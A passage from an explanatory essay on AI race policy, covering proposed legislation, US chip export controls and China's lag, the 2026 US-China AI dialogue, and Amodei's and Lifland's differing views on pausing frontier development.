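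The call for legislation is similarly ambiguous. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replies that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. A law that slowed every frontier developer equally would make restraint safer for the leader and also protect its position, so it would serve a company that cared only about safety as well as one that cared only about market share.

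### Chip controls and the gap with China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such restrictions can help a government preserve its companies' lead without requiring them to develop AI faster. In models, limits on computing power can either increase or reduce safety.

The effect of export controls on the gap is hard to measure. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. That series starts after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare against. A steady gap could mean that the controls don't work, or that China would have caught up without them.

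ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US lead. Following includes distillation, copying efficient methods, and getting ideas through hiring or spying. Chip controls do little to stop this kind of following because they restrict the hardware needed to use good ideas, not access to the ideas.

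ChinaTalk disputes the common expectation that China would keep its speed and take the lead if American companies slowed down. If American laboratories held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to learn from for about that long, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on the computing power of American companies would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, and China is short of chips.

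If ChinaTalk is right, chip controls and voluntary restraint support each other, because a leader can slow down more safely when its rival lacks the means to pass it. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were too short to test this forecast. A longer delay in releases would also be hard to interpret, because Chinese models would appear to catch up with the best public American ones even if the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, hadn't changed.

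The United States could also offer to relax its export controls if China restrains its AI development, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model trades older discoveries for restraint. So far, the US has asked for money instead. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

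### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

That announcement didn't limit how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show how far each side has got or whether it has slowed down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on December 1, Lifland (2026) still hoped the two governments would negotiate a deal to slow AI development.

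Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume at the slowest speed that kept them from losing.

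Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He considers a Chinese victory very harmful (high "enmity" in race models), which gives him a strong reason not to risk the lead for the sake of safety. He estimates the American lead at six to 12 months at most. ChinaTalk's argument suggests that the United States could spend some of that time on safety without an agreement. That doesn't refute Lifland's argument, because a lead that survives a six-month slowdown could still run out during one that lasts for years.
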